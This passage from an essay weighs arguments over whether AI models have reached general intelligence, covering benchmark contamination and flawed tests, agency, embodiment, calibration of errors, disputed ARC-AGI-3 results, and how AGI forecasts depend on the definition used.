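The comparison of evidence is less convincing. When a student wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad, we can reasonably assume that she can also follow a film and remember what her sister told her yesterday, because these abilities usually go together in people. They didn't in GPT-5, so the same result is stronger evidence of breadth in a person than in a machine. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the related point that a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but wouldn't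 be if many people had spent years making convincing imitations. He considers it good reasoning, not bias, to take into account where a performance came from. He also uses the old example of the look-up table to argue that output could never be enough.

Landgrebe and Smith criticise the benchmarks themselves. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. When OpenAI audited 138 problems on which a strong model had often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct answers make it look worse. On a newer test with private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% for similar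 models on the older test, though the newer problems were also longer and harder.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but do not show that it is impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit the problem by defining tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, so that an examiner can reword the questions or write new ones.

### Agency, bodies and reliability

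Chen and his co-authors concede that present language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but deny that intelligence requires this. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately whenever someone asks. In the comments on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that they dismiss the requirement much too quickly. He thinks it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly. If it does, a perfect oracle would be very knowledgeable but not generally intelligent.

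The paper's starting point makes this objection harder to dismiss. Deciding what needs doing seems to be a cognitive task, and people do it all day. A woman who comes home to a flooded kitchen turns off the water without waiting to be asked. But an employee who pursues only her employer's goals still has to form many smaller ones along the way, and a machine could do the same. General competence probably requires that kind of initiative, but it is less obvious that the machine must also have chosen its ultimate goals. OpenAI's charter settles part of the matter by defining AGI as "highly autonomous" systems.

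To argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, the authors say that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. The Hawking example shows that someone can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that a mind could develop without a body, because Hawking had an able one as a child. Conner adds that people who require a body usually care about feedback from the surroundings, not a human form. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, points out that if AGI means doing almost everything cognitive that humans do, and controlling movement is partly cognitive, the alien might be highly intelligent without being an AGI. The authors call the demand for a body anthropocentric, but their initial definition also uses humans as its measure.

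Some of this disagreement is about facts. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one commenter describes a test in which Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. The models drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, with "ear" pointing to a foot, for instance. The commenter attributes this to a lack of experience of the world. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, suspects that developers had joined separate language and image systems badly, and expects the fault to disappear within a few years. If it does, and the models still have no bodies, the first explanation will look much weaker.

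Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, cites a finding by law professors that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from written judgments, which often omit what really decided the case. His explanation resembles Landgrebe and Smith's point about practical knowledge that leaves no data. A robot body wouldn't obviously help, since the model lacks experience of being a judge.

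On reliability, the authors reply that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. On Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi objects that machines make mistakes of a completely different kind. By itself this isn't a reason to deny general intelligence, because performance parity allows a different pattern of errors. Another commenter gives a better reason: a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

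Suppose that two advisers each answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. The first marks 100 of her answers as doubtful, including 45 of her mistakes, so a client who checks those 100 can cut the errors to 5. The second sounds equally sure of everything, so checking 100 of his answers at random will catch only about 5 mistakes and leave 45. The first adviser is far more useful, though both are equally accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for avoiding invented facts. Researchers can measure how well newer models flag answers that may be wrong.

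Critics also object that language models need vast amounts of text to learn, while children learn concepts from a few examples. Chen and his co-authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach her level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, where the rules stay the same. But general intelligence is partly the ability to deal with things one hasn't learned yet, and the faster learner will probably do better if the rules change. Chollet defines intelligence as the speed of learning, so he could agree with Chen and his co-authors that the two players are equally skilled and still reject their conclusion.

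### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument resumed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that it "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Expansión published an article headed *AGI has arrived*, which reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that claim. Even the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Much of the argument was about whether 62.7% or 99.9% was the fair score, but even the higher score would settle little, because definitions of AGI give it such different weight.

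Marcus co-authored Hendrycks's definition, which places the kind of reasoning that the ARC tests measure in one of its ten areas. GPT-5 already had 7 out of 10 points in that area, so a perfect score there would add only 3 points to its total of 57. It would matter more whether Astra can store new memories and apply them weeks later. Its results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this isn't a trivial question, since it did much better when the software around it preserved its reasoning between turns.

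The result matters far more for Chollet's standard, because the test measures how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels. But his measure also accounts for a system's prior knowledge and experience, and outsiders don't know how much relevant practice Astra had during training. OpenAI's definition requires evidence about work, which video games can't provide. Chen and his co-authors had already accepted earlier models as generally intelligent, so they didn't need Astra's score.

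Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess lost its place in the debate after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People had valued chess because they thought nobody could play it well without broad intelligence. Deep Blue showed that this was false, so they had a reason to drop it as a test. Defenders of AI sometimes call such changes moving the goalposts, which they can be if critics drop a test only because a machine has passed it. Asking critics in advance what else they expect a machine that passes to be able to do helps distinguish an honest revision from an excuse.

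### How forecasts depend on the definition

Forecasts of AGI vary partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions about it, and its list of July 2026 gave these dates:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | About 1,800 |
| "First general AI system" | October 2032 | About 1,900 |

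The easier question requires a single system that can pass a form of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The harder one adds a longer and more hostile Turing test, programming, and the assembly of a model car by a robot. It also requires at least 75% on every subject in a large set of questions and 90% on average. Both imaginary machines would fail this last condition, the uneven one because of its score of zero and the even one because it averages only 80%. The forecast date under the stricter definition is about four years later.

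The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), used a much more demanding definition, under which an AGI must be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that it did, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Combining the experts' two figures gives, very roughly, a 40% chance by 2050.

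The definition does not explain the whole gap of about eighteen years between 2032 and 2050, because different people answered the questions and they may disagree about the speed of progress. In another report of 2026, the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating that speed. The two Metaculus dates are a cleaner comparison. AGI already exists by Chen and his co-authors' standard, while Landgrebe and Smith hold that it never will.

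### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they had a complete record of what a machine does, how it does it and how it learned. If so, they disagree about the standard for general intelligence.

Such a record would show whether a model had seen the test questions before, how much practice it needed, whether it can retain a conversation for a month, and whether it can predict when it is likely to be wrong. It would also show whether notes and web searches are good substitutes for memory. These are all factual questions, though nobody can answer some of them yet. Whether a machine needs a body is also a factual question if the claim is that machines without one will fail at certain tasks.

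The record would not settle whether a perfect oracle with no goals of its own is generally intelligent, or whether a machine that is superb in nine areas and hopeless in the tenth is closer to AGI than one that is fairly good at everything. It also would not settle whether slow learning counts against a machine that ends up performing well. *Turing cycles* (2026) replies to Chen and his co-authors that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another. That seems right, but the question still has a definite answer once someone specifies the sense.

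Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is a different kind of claim under each branch of their definition. Under the coping branch, it is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and a machine could refute it by handling ordinary responsibilities for a year. The other branch requires an intelligence "equivalent" to a human's. Unless they said which differences they would accept, they could keep denying that a machine had such an intelligence, whatever it did.
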